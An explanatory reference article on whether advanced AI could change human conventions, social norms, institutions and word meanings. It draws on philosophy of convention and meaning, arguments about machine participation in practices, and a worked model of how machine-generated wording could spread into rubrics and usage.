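# Could Advanced AI Shape Human Norms, Institutions and Meanings?

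## What it means for AI to shape norms, institutions and meaning

Artificial intelligence (AI) can affect a society by doing work under its existing rules, and it might also change those rules. Suppose a language model, an AI system that has learned from large amounts of text and generates new text in response to a prompt, writes a better answer to a history exam than a student does. The examiners give the model's answer a higher mark under their existing mark scheme, so the standard stays the same. Now suppose that, after some years of reading such answers, the examiners come to treat the model's way of writing (its order of points, cautious qualifications and recurring phrases) as what a good answer looks like, and they mark students by how closely they match it. The standard would have changed even if the model had not improved, and students who have never used a language model would have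 to meet it too.

AI's capability is a separate question from whether it could change standards in this way and how much that would matter, though people may well defer more readily to a more capable system.

### How people usually assess AI

Developers and researchers mostly measure AI systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with an agreed way of scoring the answers, used to compare systems with each other or with people. Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for a machine that rivals humans in all abilities, have often been based on performance too. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) collected several of these definitions. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2005, the computer scientist Nils Nilsson had proposed an "employment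 test", which measures progress by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines can do acceptably. Another proposal was to test whether a system could turn $100,000 into $1 million over several months. "Levels of AGI", a 2023 framework, rejected economic value as the only measure but still graded systems by what they can accomplish.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that these choices look technical but are judgements about what is worth doing. They argue that intelligence is a "thick" concept, meaning that it both describes and evaluates, as "health" does. They recall the psychologist Edwin Boring's 1923 remark that intelligence is what the tests test. Boring worried that testers had set aside most of what people mean by the word and kept the part they could measure.

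A simpler limit of benchmarks is that somebody has to set the standard before an answer can be scored, so the score can't register a change in the standard. The score also doesn't track what people do with the answer afterwards, such as whether a teacher pastes it into a handout that the school then uses for ten years. A mediocre system built into every word processor could change people's idea of good prose more than a brilliant one with few users. Benchmarks are useful for what they measure, but they are not suited to measuring this kind of influence.

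### Conventions and social norms

In everyday speech, "convention", "norm" and "rule" overlap in meaning. Philosophers distinguish them, and the differences affect what would count as evidence.

A convention is a regular way of doing something that people keep to because they expect others to keep to it. Driving on the right is the stock example. The philosopher David Lewis analysed conventions as solutions to coordination problems, in which people could match their actions in more than one way and each of them mainly wants a match. Two friends want to dine together and do not care whether they go to Luigi's or Fabio's. If they pick the same restaurant, each gets a payoff of 1; if they pick different ones, each gets 0. Lewis's definition of 1969, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) reproduces, concerns a regularity R in the behaviour of a population whose members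 keep facing the same type of situation. R is a convention if these conditions hold:

- everyone conforms to R;
- everyone expects everyone else to conform;
- everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions;
- everyone wants full conformity to R, so long as at least all but one conform;
- everyone would want full conformity to some rival regularity R′ on the same proviso, where nobody can follow R and R′ at once.

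The conditions must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows they hold, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. (Lewis later loosened the definition to allow for exceptions.) The clause about R′ is there because conventions are arbitrary; for example, everyone could have driven on the left. But once a convention is in place, it sustains itself because nobody gains by departing from it alone.

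Philosophers have attacked nearly every part of this account. Tyler Burge, for example, imagined an isolated society with a single language, whose members believe for religious reasons that no other language is possible. He argued that their language is still conventional, even though they don't know it has alternatives. If he is right, people can follow a convention for generations without noticing that they could have had a different one.

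A social norm is a rule people follow because they expect others to follow it and believe others expect the same of them. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines it more exactly in *The Rules We Live By* (2006). On her definition, a rule is a social norm in a population if enough people know that it exists and applies to a given type of situation, and prefer to follow it on two conditions. They must believe that enough others follow it (*empirical expectations*) and that enough others think they ought to follow it (*normative expectations*). Some people also need the prospect of reward or punishment. How many others are "enough" varies from person to person.

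Unlike conventions, which settle cases where everybody wants to match, norms apply where interests conflict. Bicchieri illustrates this with the prisoner's dilemma. Two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect; if only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets nothing. Someone who cares only about the payoff will defect whatever the other player does. Someone who follows a norm of cooperation ranks mutual cooperation first and mutual defection second, and so cooperates when expecting cooperation and defects when expecting defection. The norm therefore turns a conflict into a coordination problem, and its solution depends on what each player believes about the other.

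A norm can therefore shift when people change their minds about what others do or approve of, even if their private moral views stay the same. For the same reason, behaviour alone is poor evidence of a norm. Bicchieri points out that she brushes her teeth whether or not she expects anyone else to. If millions of people began their emails with a phrase that a language model had suggested, a norm might be forming, or they might each use the phrase regardless of what they expected others to do.

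Lewis thought that conventions tend to turn into norms. Once everybody conforms, each person can see that the others expect and prefer conformity, and anyone who departs from the pattern invites reproach. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert replied that this shows only a tendency, because people could in principle keep to a convention without ever treating it as binding. A tendency is still enough to worry about here. A phrase that people adopt because it is handy could become one that readers criticize a writer for leaving out, though only evidence can show how often that happens.

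### Institutions and shared meanings

An institution is a lasting system of rules, roles and powers that exists because people collectively accept it. Money is the standard example. Searle (2006), in *Social Ontology*, argues that physics and chemistry are not enough to make a piece of paper a twenty-dollar bill, because people also have to treat it as money. On his account, such rules have the general form "X counts as Y in context C". In his example, a community builds a wall around its dwellings, which keeps people out because it is hard to climb. The wall decays until only a line of stones remains. The line still keeps people out, but only because everyone accepts that it has the status of a boundary they must not cross.

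The status brings rights and duties. The owner of a house, for example, may keep others out and must pay the tax on it. One status can also be built on another. Certain noises count as an English sentence, uttering the sentence counts as making a promise, and making the promise counts as entering a contract. Some statuses don't even need a physical object. A society could have money without notes or coins, as long as it kept a record of how much each person had. The lack of a record can also limit what owners can do with their property. Searle borrows an example from the economist Hernando de Soto, who observed that many people in poorer countries hold land that everyone around them recognises as theirs, yet cannot borrow against it because they have no title deed.

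Searle argues that none of this could exist without language, or at least some system of symbols. A dog can watch a man carry a ball across a line, but it cannot see a touchdown, because the physical event is a touchdown only if people represent it as one. This gives some reason to single out language models among machines, since they produce language, which people use to write contracts, judgments and deeds. It does not imply that the models have any power over contracts. If a model prints "this contract is void", the contract still stands until someone with the authority to void it does so.

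Word meanings are also communal, though in a different way, partly because they are conventions. Another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains Lewis's view that a community benefits from shared meanings, and that those meanings are arbitrary, since other communities use other sentences to say the same thing. The philosopher Hilary Putnam added a second reason, which he called the division of linguistic labour. Putnam said he could not tell an elm from a beech, and thought of both simply as common deciduous trees. Yet when he said "elm" he meant elms, because other people in his community could tell the two apart. Similarly, many people buy and wear gold, but only a few know how to test for it, and everyone else relies on them.

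Some philosophers accept that ordinary speakers defer to experts but deny that the experts fix what a speaker's own word means. Putnam himself held that meaning depends partly on the world. What makes something gold is its physical nature, so a consensus of jewellers could not turn brass into gold. Words such as "plagiarism" or "reasonable" have no comparable physical nature behind them, so their meaning depends more on the community's practice. A change in whom people consult about hard cases could, over time, change what these words cover.

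### Three claims that people run together

The claim that AI is changing our language or culture can mean at least three things. Each requires different evidence, and any one could be true while the others are false.

The mildest effect is that AI changes which words people use. For example, students pick up a model's vocabulary and use it in their essays. This lexical change may matter no more than other fashions in word choice.

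A stronger claim is that AI changes what people treat as correct. This happens if the examiners start to mark down essays that lack the model's balanced paragraphs, and students come to expect it. In Bicchieri's terms, normative expectations have then formed. The claim also covers conceptual change, which is a change in the distinctions people draw and the inferences they accept. If teachers came to call an essay "original" whenever no software flagged it as copied, the meaning of the word would change, but this could not be detected by counting words.

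The third claim is that AI acquires a say in setting the rules. The exam board lets a model draft the mark scheme, or decides that the model's score is the official grade. In Searle's formula, the output now *counts as* a grade. The vocabulary of the essays might not change at all, and teachers might think the grades are wrong; the grades would still decide who gets into university. As Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, point out, machine outputs can gain authority through delegation and organisational rules even if the system has no human understanding of its role. (Whether a machine can itself take part in a norm is a separate dispute.)

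Writers can easily slip from a claim about one of the three to a claim about another. For example, someone might show that a word has become more common since people began using chatbots, then conclude that machines are changing human values. A change in vocabulary could lead to a change in values, but each step between them needs its own support.

### Four dimensions of risk

How bad any such change would be depends on several things that vary independently.

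Scale is the number of people a change reaches, and depth is how much it alters their lives or thinking. A fashionable word may reach hundreds of millions of people and alter almost nothing. If a single benefits office adopts a new test of who counts as disabled, the change may reach only a few thousand people but determine whether they can pay their rent.

Contestability is whether people can still see the rule, object to it and get a hearing. Formal appeals are part of this, but people can also lose contestability by misjudging what others think. Bicchieri describes how most people in a group may dislike a norm while each believes that the others sincerely support it. Everyone complies, takes the others' compliance as proof of support, and stays silent. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Members of Burge's isolated society could hardly object to a convention either, since they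 cannot imagine an alternative.

Reversibility is whether people could undo the change if they wanted to. It differs from contestability, since a norm can be easy to challenge but hard to reverse. Anyone may argue in public that a country should drive on the other side of the road, but no driver can switch alone and a collective switch is expensive. Bicchieri notes that many harmful norms are hard to get rid of once established, but suggests that norms about private behaviour may collapse quickly when it becomes public how many people were breaking them, even though nobody had dared to question them.

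The worst case would be a deep and widespread change that people could do little to contest or reverse. If people can still argue about such a change and reverse it, it is closer to how culture has ordinarily changed.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

Philosophical argument can clarify what would count as a change in a norm and whether a proposed route to one makes sense, but it cannot show how often anyone takes that route. As Yasseri and colleagues observe, experiments can identify causes because researchers control the conditions. They don't establish whether an effect lasts outside the laboratory. Simulations let researchers watch group dynamics that are hard to observe directly, but researchers must assume that people would behave like the simulated agents. Records of speech and writing capture behaviour in natural settings, but attributing a change in them to AI requires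 an estimate of how the language would have developed without it. Fields such as Go, where AI already outperforms people, can be studied over a longer period, but their communities are rather unusual. The rules and decisions of courts and schools are the most direct evidence of who has formal authority, but they are weak evidence of what people privately accept.

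## Can a system that holds no norms change human ones?

Social norms depend on what people expect of one another, and institutions depend on what people collectively accept. Many philosophers think that a language model neither expects nor accepts anything. If they are right, it might seem that a model can work under human norms but not change them. Writers on this question disagree more about what it takes to change other people's rules than about what the models are.

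### The exclusion argument

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that language models stand outside the practices that their text enters. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Norms and institutions need participants whom others can hold to their commitments.
2. Nobody can hold an AI system to a commitment.
3. AI systems therefore perform in human practices without taking part in them.

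The emphasis on commitments comes from two philosophers. Ludwig Wittgenstein distinguished following a rule from producing behaviour that happens to fit it. A machine can print correct sums without following the rule of addition, because following a rule means taking part in a practice in which others may check, correct and question what one does. Robert Brandom described such a practice as a kind of scorekeeping. When someone tells a colleague that the meeting is at three, she makes a commitment, and the colleague may rely on it, ask how she knows, and complain if she is wrong.

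Fenoglio claims that in an exchange with a language model, only people decide whether an output is correct and answer for the consequences of acting on it. An output that no person takes up has no standing. On this account, a more capable model would not change this, because standing depends on the model's position in a practice, not on its behaviour. Even accurate reports about its own inner workings would not count as commitments unless others could challenge the model, sanction it and make it bear the consequences.

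Some people do treat chatbots as answerable for what they output. According to *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, most researchers assign responsibility for a chatbot's words to its owners, but people cannot make sense of talking to a chatbot unless they attribute the words to the chatbot itself. This somewhat complicates Fenoglio's view that a community confers standing on its members, since a community could then presumably confer it on machines too. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions might do so. The claim that nobody can hold an AI system to a commitment seems to be at least as much about present human arrangements as about machines.

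The contrast between people who follow rules and machines that match patterns is also open to doubt. In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) model people as completing patterns, much as a language model does. On their theory, people act by working out what someone like them would do in the circumstances, and social sanctions help to keep the norm in place. If they are right, language models can't be excluded just because they complete patterns. Fenoglio's conclusion could still hold, since it rests on who is open to sanction and challenge.

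Even if the exclusion argument succeeds, AI systems could still change norms. Dictionaries and price indexes have no commitments, but people settle quarrels about words by looking in a dictionary, and where leases tie the rent to a price index, a change in how statisticians calculate it changes what tenants owe. *Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026) mentions two further cases from social theory. Donald MacKenzie showed that financial models can shape the markets they describe, and Ian Hacking described "looping effects", in which classifying people changes how they behave, and their behaviour then changes the classification.

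The comparison is imperfect because a dictionary has editors and a statistical office can explain why it dropped an item from the index. Chatbot answers could lead thousands of schools to adopt one definition of a word without anyone having chosen it. Fenoglio would reply that the people who built, authorised and used the system remain responsible. That seems right, but assigning responsibility for an effect doesn't make the effect any smaller. Fenoglio accepts that human communities can stabilise error and manipulation as well as truth, and that more capable models produce more persuasive text.

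A further difficulty is that "uptake" might involve very little. If no examiner reads the essays once the exam board has made a model's score the official grade, people have accepted the outputs only by accepting a general rule about them, and each grade takes effect without anyone's judgement. Fenoglio says that removing people from one point in a delegated system only postpones the human assessment to a later stage, but the universities may have filled their places by then.

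### The participation argument

*The Participation Game* (Kennedy and Phillips, 2023) proposes a test of whether machines can join people in deciding what things are and what they count as. The test is based on the parlour game *Categories*. Four to six players draw a random letter and race to write down a word beginning with it for each of about a dozen categories. They then read out their lists and argue about doubtful entries, such as "flamingo" under "fowl", which the group accepts or rejects by majority vote. An accepted word scores two points if nobody else wrote it and one point otherwise.

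In the participation game, at least one player is an AI system. Everyone knows which, and the AI has to influence people anyway. This reverses Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine succeeds by passing for a human in conversation.

The game starts from the claim that people construct social categories largely by talking, as they name things, argue about borderline cases and reach some collective agreement. Kennedy and Phillips claim that a participant can sway this process by being creative and persuasive, without thinking or understanding as humans do. If AI systems become creative and persuasive enough, they can help shape the categories. They don't need formal power either. Kennedy and Phillips borrow an idea from the social theorist Steven Lukes, who held that besides dictating decisions or controlling the agenda, people can exercise power by influencing what others take to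 be true or right. They observe that innovators from the fringes of society often outmanoeuvre people with more traditional kinds of power.

They also point out that people judge whether something is legitimate at two levels, by their own beliefs and by what they think the relevant group believes. Expectations play a similar role in social norms, which suggests that an AI could influence norms without being especially good at argument. A chatbot that gave many people the same false impression of what everyone else accepts could shift a norm without changing anyone's private opinion of it.

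Kennedy and Phillips propose the game but report no results from it. In 2023 they treated capable artificial players as a future possibility, but few people would now doubt that a chatbot can make a case for the flamingo. It is less clear what winning would establish. A ruling in the game lasts only until the end of the evening, so a good player might win every argument without changing how anybody uses the word "fowl" the next day. Legal and medical categories last longer because people write them into forms and act on them for years.

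The game also combines persuasion with authority. Its rules treat the artificial player like any other, so it presumably gets a vote. In a five-player game with three machines, the machines could then approve one another's words without persuading either human. They would have this power because the humans had agreed to the rules. Outside the game, a system can have one without the other. A chatbot might persuade every member of an exam board without having a seat on it, or it might give the deciding score without persuading anyone.

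Fenoglio disagrees with Kennedy and Phillips less than it first appears, because they mean different things by participation. Fenoglio means being open to challenge and sanction, while Kennedy and Phillips mean having influence in the conversation. The worry is that a system could have influence without accountability. Kennedy and Phillips recognize this problem. They compare existing ways of dividing responsibility, such as those between children and parents, companies and their managers, and trainees and the professionals who supervise them, and conclude that it is too early to say which would suit AI.

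### Interpretation without people

In the participation game, people hear the argument and can answer back. Jelinek, Glauner and colleagues (2026), in *The Post-Turing Condition*, worry about a future in which machines settle interpretations mainly among themselves. They describe human subjectivity under four headings:

- **Perception** is a person's situated access to the world and to their own inner life.
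- **Representation** turns that experience into symbols, images and schemas.
- **Meaning** arises between people, when several of them attend to the same object and can disagree about it.
- **The real** is the physical world, which causes and anchors experience but which no description fully captures.

According to Jelinek and colleagues, today's language models work only with representation, since they learn correlations in what people have written. A later kind of system might combine representation with perception by continually updating a model of its surroundings from its own point of view. They call this "artificial subjectivity", though they do not mean that the system would be conscious. If many such systems interacted without continuous human mediation, the result would be "synthetic sociality". The systems would compare how each represents the same object, notice differences, and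 either negotiate them or let them stand.

Suppose an insurer's AI agent and a hospital's AI agent process claims for urgent surgery. After thousands of claims, they come to treat an operation as urgent only if it takes place within 48 hours of diagnosis. No doctor, patient or manager chose that limit. Jelinek and colleagues think meaning in the full sense requires human subjects, so they would say the agents had only coordinated in a way that resembles creating it. Even so, a patient who had the operation on the third day would have to pay for it, because the agents would not count it as urgent.

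Fenoglio discusses experiments in which interacting models arrive at shared conventions, and says these are stable patterns that become norms only if people take them up at some point. On this view, an exchange that no human ever reads could have effects but would have no standing as communication. In the insurance case, I doubt that much depends on whether we call the boundary a norm, because what matters to the patient is whether anyone can discover it, object to it and get it changed.

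Jelinek and colleagues propose "quadrangulation" as a remedy, which adds a human subject to the triangle formed by two agents and an object. The agents would learn to treat their own interpretation as incomplete until they had taken account of a human one, rather than having a supervisor approve the result from outside. A system would fail the test if its agents converged on an interpretation that people could no longer dispute or revise. The insurance agents would have to treat their 48-hour boundary as provisional and open to objection from doctors and patients.

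Jelinek and colleagues present their framework as a vocabulary for thinking about such systems, and it is useful for that, but they offer no experiment or implementation. They also leave the hard questions unanswered, including how a developer would train this kind of dependence, how an auditor could tell that it was missing, and which humans should count when, for example, doctors and insurers disagree about what is urgent. A clerk who clicked "approve" on every case would technically meet the proposal's requirements while defeating its purpose. I am also not convinced that artificial perception has to come first, since the conventions that Fenoglio discusses already arose among language models.

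### Do a model's words mean anything?

A longer-running dispute concerns whether a model's output has any meaning. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that training on the form of language alone cannot teach a system how forms relate to meanings, as Mandelkern and Linzen explain in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023). A text-only model has never seen or tasted an apple, so it is natural to doubt that its word "apple" is about apples.

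Mandelkern and Linzen reply with a story about a logic student, Luke, whose only information about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano is a false sentence saying that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete. Kurt Gödel proved this. When Luke texts the sentence to a friend, he says something false about Peano, even though the only substantial thing he believes about Peano is true only of Gödel. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, it would not be about anybody. Luke's message is about Peano because Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. This is a form of externalism, the view that what words are about depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. A model's training text has the same kind of history, so Mandelkern and Linzen think the model's words may refer too. They leave open whether a model really belongs to the community.

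Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, go further, holding that what an AI system's output is about depends on the system's external relations to the world rather than its internal computations. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, object that a speaker's intentions also matter. In their example, Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", meaning the animal, when everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Most people would judge that she said something false, although her listeners' interpretation would make it true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models lack the intentions needed to settle such cases. Following the philosopher Saul Kripke, they add that someone who borrows a name must intend to use it as others do. A person who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark is not using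 it to refer to the emperor. Ostertag (2025), in *LMs and Externalism*, notes that some philosophers reject this requirement, and that if they are right, nothing should prevent a model's words from referring.

Stone and Stojnić (2026) argue in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* that intentions don't determine which word a speaker has used, even when the speaker is human. Someone who intends to say "tennis racket" but says "tennis bat" has still used the word "bat". Stone and Stojnić think conventional words with the right history are meaningful whether or not a mind produced them, and that calling a chatbot's output meaningful doesn't mean endorsing it.

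We can assess a model's influence on people without first settling whether its output has meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye themselves say that readers give model output an "ersatz" meaning by pretending that a competent speaker produced it, and that readers can gain knowledge this way. If a reader can learn a fact from a strictly meaningless string, they can surely also pick up a way of using a word from it.

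### The externalist argument

Liapis and Panagopoulos point out that this debate has mostly concerned how models could get meaning from a community, and has rarely considered how the models' output might then affect the community's meanings. If externalism is right that a word's meaning depends partly on how a community uses it and on whom its members defer to, then anything that enters that use or receives that deference can help to change the meaning, whether or not it understands the word.

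Suppose a mother learns that three classmates have left her daughter out of a group chat, and asks a chatbot whether this is bullying. The chatbot says that bullying normally involves repeated, deliberate harm by people with more power, so a single exclusion probably doesn't qualify. She decides not to complain to the school.

So far the meaning of "bullying" may not have changed. De Brabanter and Leclercq (2023), in *From Semantic Deference to Semantic Externalism to Metasemantic Disagreement*, discuss a student who learns the term "synecdoche" from a teacher. The student relies on the teacher for knowledge, but what the word means when the student uses it depends on the best experts in rhetoric, to whom the teacher also defers. Thuns makes a similar point in *Semantic Deference and Groundedness*. When a passer-by says that the White House faces a subpoena, we naturally take "subpoena" as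 legal experts would. The mother may also be treating the chatbot as a source of information about a standard that other people set. If so, a wrong answer gives her a false belief about bullying but doesn't change what the word means.

Suppose that many parents and teachers ask chatbots and get much the same answer. They begin to correct one another, saying that a single incident "isn't really bullying", and children grow up hearing this from adults who have never consulted a chatbot. Green observes in *Philosophy of AI* that misuse can change a word's meaning, but only if enough speakers misuse it. "Beg the question" once meant only to assume what is in dispute, and through widespread misuse it came to mean "raise the question" as well. If schools then wrote the repeated-harm test into their policies, staff would defer to the policy, and the school's form might have no category for a single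 serious attack on a child.

Even then, it could be hard to say what had changed. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how, when rapid technological change puts pressure on a word, the concept may have shifted, or the things it applies to, or the criteria people use to apply it, or all three. In the case of "bullying", children may simply have moved their quarrels online. Stojnić's theory adds another possibility, that an apparent change of meaning involves people tacitly coining a new word that sounds the same. The old word "bullying" would then keep its meaning while people increasingly used the new one, though this would not help the child with no box to tick.

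The argument applies less well to words such as "gold", whose meaning depends partly on the physical world. It also doesn't show that a model would push usage in a new direction. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) reports that the philosopher Patrick Butlin has argued that models in effect defer to people, because training adjusts their use of words to patterns in human usage. A chatbot might therefore repeat the definition of bullying that most people already had, and make it harder to change. But if people then defer to the chatbot, each is following the other. An accidental shift in a word's meaning could then last if neither the physical world nor a recognised authority helps to fix that meaning.

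### Where the predictions differ

None of these positions requires a model to understand a norm before it can affect one. They also more or less agree that today's language models exert influence through people who use, believe or act on their output.

The arguments differ on what would increase AI's influence on human norms. Kennedy and Phillips's argument implies that this influence should grow as systems become more creative and persuasive, even when everyone knows they are machines. On the externalist argument, influence depends more on how many people consult a system and how readily they defer to it. A dull chatbot that most parents use could then change the meaning of "bullying" more than a brilliant, persuasive one that fewer of them use. Fenoglio's argument doesn't predict how much influence AI will have, but it implies that people remain responsible however large that influence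 becomes.

Fenoglio differs from Jelinek and colleagues on exchanges between machines. If Fenoglio is right that these exchanges get their standing from later human assessment, people who come across a usage that machines have established should still be able to reject it. Jelinek and colleagues fear that people will arrive too late, or find a system that no longer responds to their objections. Researchers should be able to test these views by letting agents establish a category and then measuring how easily people can overturn it.

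Externalists also differ about technical language. *A step toward dynamic externalism* (López García, 2026) explains changes in specialised vocabulary by what happens within expert communities. On such a view, the public could misuse "subpoena" for years with a chatbot's help, and the word would keep its legal meaning until lawyers began to use it differently. Someone who thinks common usage settles meaning would expect the public's version to become a second, legitimate sense well before then, as happened with "beg the question".

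## How machine output could become a human norm

A chatbot's answer changes little if nobody uses it, so an account of how AI could change norms has to explain how some AI output stays in use and becomes binding on people. The most developed account is Liapis and Panagopoulos's "recursive semantic normalization". People adopt wording that a language model has generated, reuse it and build it into their institutions, until it affects how other people write and what they accept as correct. The process is recursive because each round's result becomes part of the starting conditions for the next.

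They call their broader view "technohybridism". They argue that where people regularly write with AI, researchers should study the people, models and institutions together as one "hybrid semantic system", because none of these alone determines which wordings survive. Their paper is theoretical and reports no new data. It is useful mainly because it divides a rather vague worry into steps that researchers can check separately.

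### The six components

Their main illustration is a school. Teachers adopt phrases that a model has generated for marking criteria or feedback, reuse them in other classes, and eventually write them into the rubric, the grid of criteria they mark against. Suppose that one of these phrases is "considers multiple perspectives". The six components of the account would then look like this:

- **Domain of practice:** a setting in which people perform the same communicative task again and again, such as writing feedback on essays in one school system. Teachers can praise an essay in many ways, and some ways are more common than others.
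- **Candidate space:** the range of wordings that models actually propose for the task. A chatbot might often suggest "considers multiple perspectives" and almost never "has the courage to take a side".
- **Selection:** the standards by which people judge the proposals. One teacher might delete the phrase as too grand for twelve-year-olds, while another keeps it.
- **Uptake:** how often people use what the model proposes. This includes *appropriation*, as when a teacher who has seen the phrase in a chatbot's drafts writes it months later without help.
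- **Persistence:** how long the wording stays in circulation. Pupils may forget a comment on one essay within a week, but a line in the rubric could last ten years.
- **Counterfactual baseline:** how teachers would have written if none of them had taken up any machine text. Teacher-training courses might have spread the phrase anyway.

The change attributable to machines is the difference between the feedback that teachers actually write and this baseline.

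People can adopt a model's wording without giving it much thought. A teacher with thirty reports to finish by Friday may accept the wording because it is already on the screen. Liapis and Panagopoulos cite a finding that the estimated share of machine-modified text in peer reviews for AI conferences was higher close to the deadline. They suggest that workload may matter as much as people's attitudes to AI.

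In other cases people adopt a phrase because it seems exactly right. A scientist with an intuition she can't yet put into words asks a model for several formulations, finds that one of them "clicks", and develops the idea in those terms. Her idea could have developed in several ways, and the wording she recognized as apt helped determine which. Liapis and Panagopoulos call this *retrospective stabilization*. If thousands of scientists choose from similar suggestions, their half-formed ideas may develop in similar ways.

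### Five propositions

Liapis and Panagopoulos draw five propositions from these components. The simplest is that generating text does not by itself create a norm. A chatbot could produce a million school reports without affecting how teachers write, if the teachers deleted them all or used each one once and forgot it.

They also distinguish between reproducing a usage and transforming it. If 10% of teachers' comments already mention "multiple perspectives", and so do 10% of the machine-written comments that teachers adopt, the phrase becomes no more common. Part of the usage now depends on machines, but a researcher could not detect this by counting words and would need records of where the comments came from.

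Power over the process is uneven. An exam board that puts the phrase into its rubric has more effect than a teacher who uses it in one comment. Developers have a different kind of power, because they influence which wordings the model produces. Teachers can't select a wording the model never produces, though they can still think of one without its help.

When many people use the same few models, their choices also become correlated. Teachers who invent their own phrases will tend to change usage in different ways, but if ten thousand teachers with similar standards choose from the same chatbot's suggestions, they will change it in the same way without coordinating.

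The remaining proposition is that small effects can add up if they continue for long enough, which is easier to see with numbers.

### A worked example

Liapis and Panagopoulos state their model in words. The following equation is this reference's own simplification of it, and the numbers are invented. Let *s* be the share of texts in a domain that use a phrase, *m* the share of adopted machine text that uses it, and *u* the share of each period's text that people take from machines and keep. Then:

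next *s* = (1 − *u*)*s* + *um*

The first term represents text that continues as before, and the second represents machine text that people have added. Suppose that 10% of teachers' comments initially use the phrase, 60% of adopted machine comments use it, and *u* is 5%. After one period, *s* is 0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 60% = 12.5%, an increase teachers would hardly notice. After 10 periods *s* is about 30%, and after 20 it is about 42%.

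Each period closes a fraction *u* of the gap between *s* and *m*. After *t* periods, starting from *s*₀, the share is:

*s* = *m* − (*m* − *s*₀)(1 − *u*)^*t*

So *m* determines the share that usage approaches, and *u* determines how fast. If *u* were only 1%, the share would be about 19% after 20 periods, but it would still be approaching 60%.

Suppose that after period 10 writers start to avoid the phrase because readers see it as a sign of machine writing (something like this may have happened to "delve"). If *m* falls to 10%, *s* is about 22% at period 20. The phrase is declining but still twice as common as at the start, because much of the earlier text remains in use. The phrase can decline even if the model's output stays the same, since *m* measures only what writers adopt.

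Liapis and Panagopoulos expect some people to find it easier than others to avoid such phrases. A chatbot may help a parent who struggles with formal English by writing a complaint that the school takes seriously, but it also makes her more reliant on the wording that models tend to produce. A confident writer can do without the chatbot and may gain status by not sounding like one.

If developers instead release a retrained model after period 10 that matches current usage exactly, *m* becomes 30%, the same as *s*, and the share stays there. Liapis and Panagopoulos would call the phrase normalized in a strong sense, because the loop now reproduces it. A teacher comparing the new model's feedback with her colleagues' would find nothing unusual about it.

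The equation assumes that the phrase would have stayed at 10% without machines, so the whole rise to 42% counts as their effect. If the phrase would have reached 25% anyway, machines would account for only 17 percentage points. The equation also gives every text equal weight, so it can't represent the exam board's greater power. It shows that a small, steady effect could become large, but we would need to measure *u* and *m* to find out whether one has.

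### When a habit becomes a norm

Even if 42% of comments mention multiple perspectives, this may be only a common phrase. An obvious objection to the whole account is that it confuses what people often write with what they ought to write. Liapis and Panagopoulos agree that frequency alone doesn't make a norm, and that a model can't authorize one by generating a sentence. They propose three signs that people have turned a regularity into a norm:

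- **Correction:** people treat departures from the form as mistakes. Teachers take marks off an essay that argues one side well.
- **Expectation:** people expect others to use the form and believe that others expect it of them. A pupil who leaves out the opposing view feels the need to explain why.
- **Codification:** people write the form into a template, style guide or rubric that binds those who come later.

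None of this requires anyone to know that the phrase came from a machine.

Some of the signs are better evidence of a social norm than others. Expectation is closest to Bicchieri's definition, which rests on what people believe others do and approve of. A rubric can be a rule set by the exam board that pupils follow for the marks, even if every teacher dislikes it. Social norms and formal rules both matter, but finding the phrase in a rubric would show only that it had formal authority.

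Another objection is that people still decide what to accept, so the norms remain theirs. Liapis and Panagopoulos agree that human judgement is indispensable, but reply that people's standards can change too. A teacher who has read hundreds of balanced model answers may find a one-sided essay crude when she would once have called it bold. They use the term *normative feedback* for this process, in which what has become familiar comes to seem appropriate. Machine output then influences human approval, so that approval can't serve as an independent check on it. The reply shows that human approval gives less protection than it seems to, but not how much less, since teachers also learn their standards from books, colleagues and their own schooling.

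The machine origin of a phrase also becomes harder to see as people adopt it. When a respected teacher says in a meeting that good essays "consider multiple perspectives", a phrase picked up from AI output, her colleagues treat it as her opinion. Liapis and Panagopoulos call this effect *provenance laundering*. A rule that schools must label AI-generated documents would not prevent it, because people can keep repeating a phrase after they have stopped using the document in which it first appeared.

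Organizations can then spread the wording further. Drawing on older sociological work, Liapis and Panagopoulos describe three ways in which organizations come to resemble one another: authorities impose a template, organizations copy others when they are unsure what to do, and professional training teaches everyone the same practice. For example, a school without an AI policy might copy one that the head of a successful school nearby drafted with a chatbot, and so adopt the chatbot's wording without using a chatbot itself.

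### Who sets the candidate space

Developers affect which wordings a model proposes by choosing its training data, tuning it later, and writing rules for how it should behave. A model is unlikely to propose expressions that were rare in its training data. Liapis and Panagopoulos worry that users may therefore seldom see ways of describing experience that are common in marginalized groups or smaller language communities.

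The effect of tuning is easier to measure. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) compared two versions of a small Llama model from Meta. The Base version had only the initial training, while the Instruct version had further training, including on people's preferences between answers. Both versions wrote continuations of the first halves of 9,853 biomedical abstracts from 2020. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the Base text and 51.4 times in the Instruct text. Instruct used 814 words significantly more often than Base did, and it used 813 of those significantly more often than the human authors did in the real second halves.

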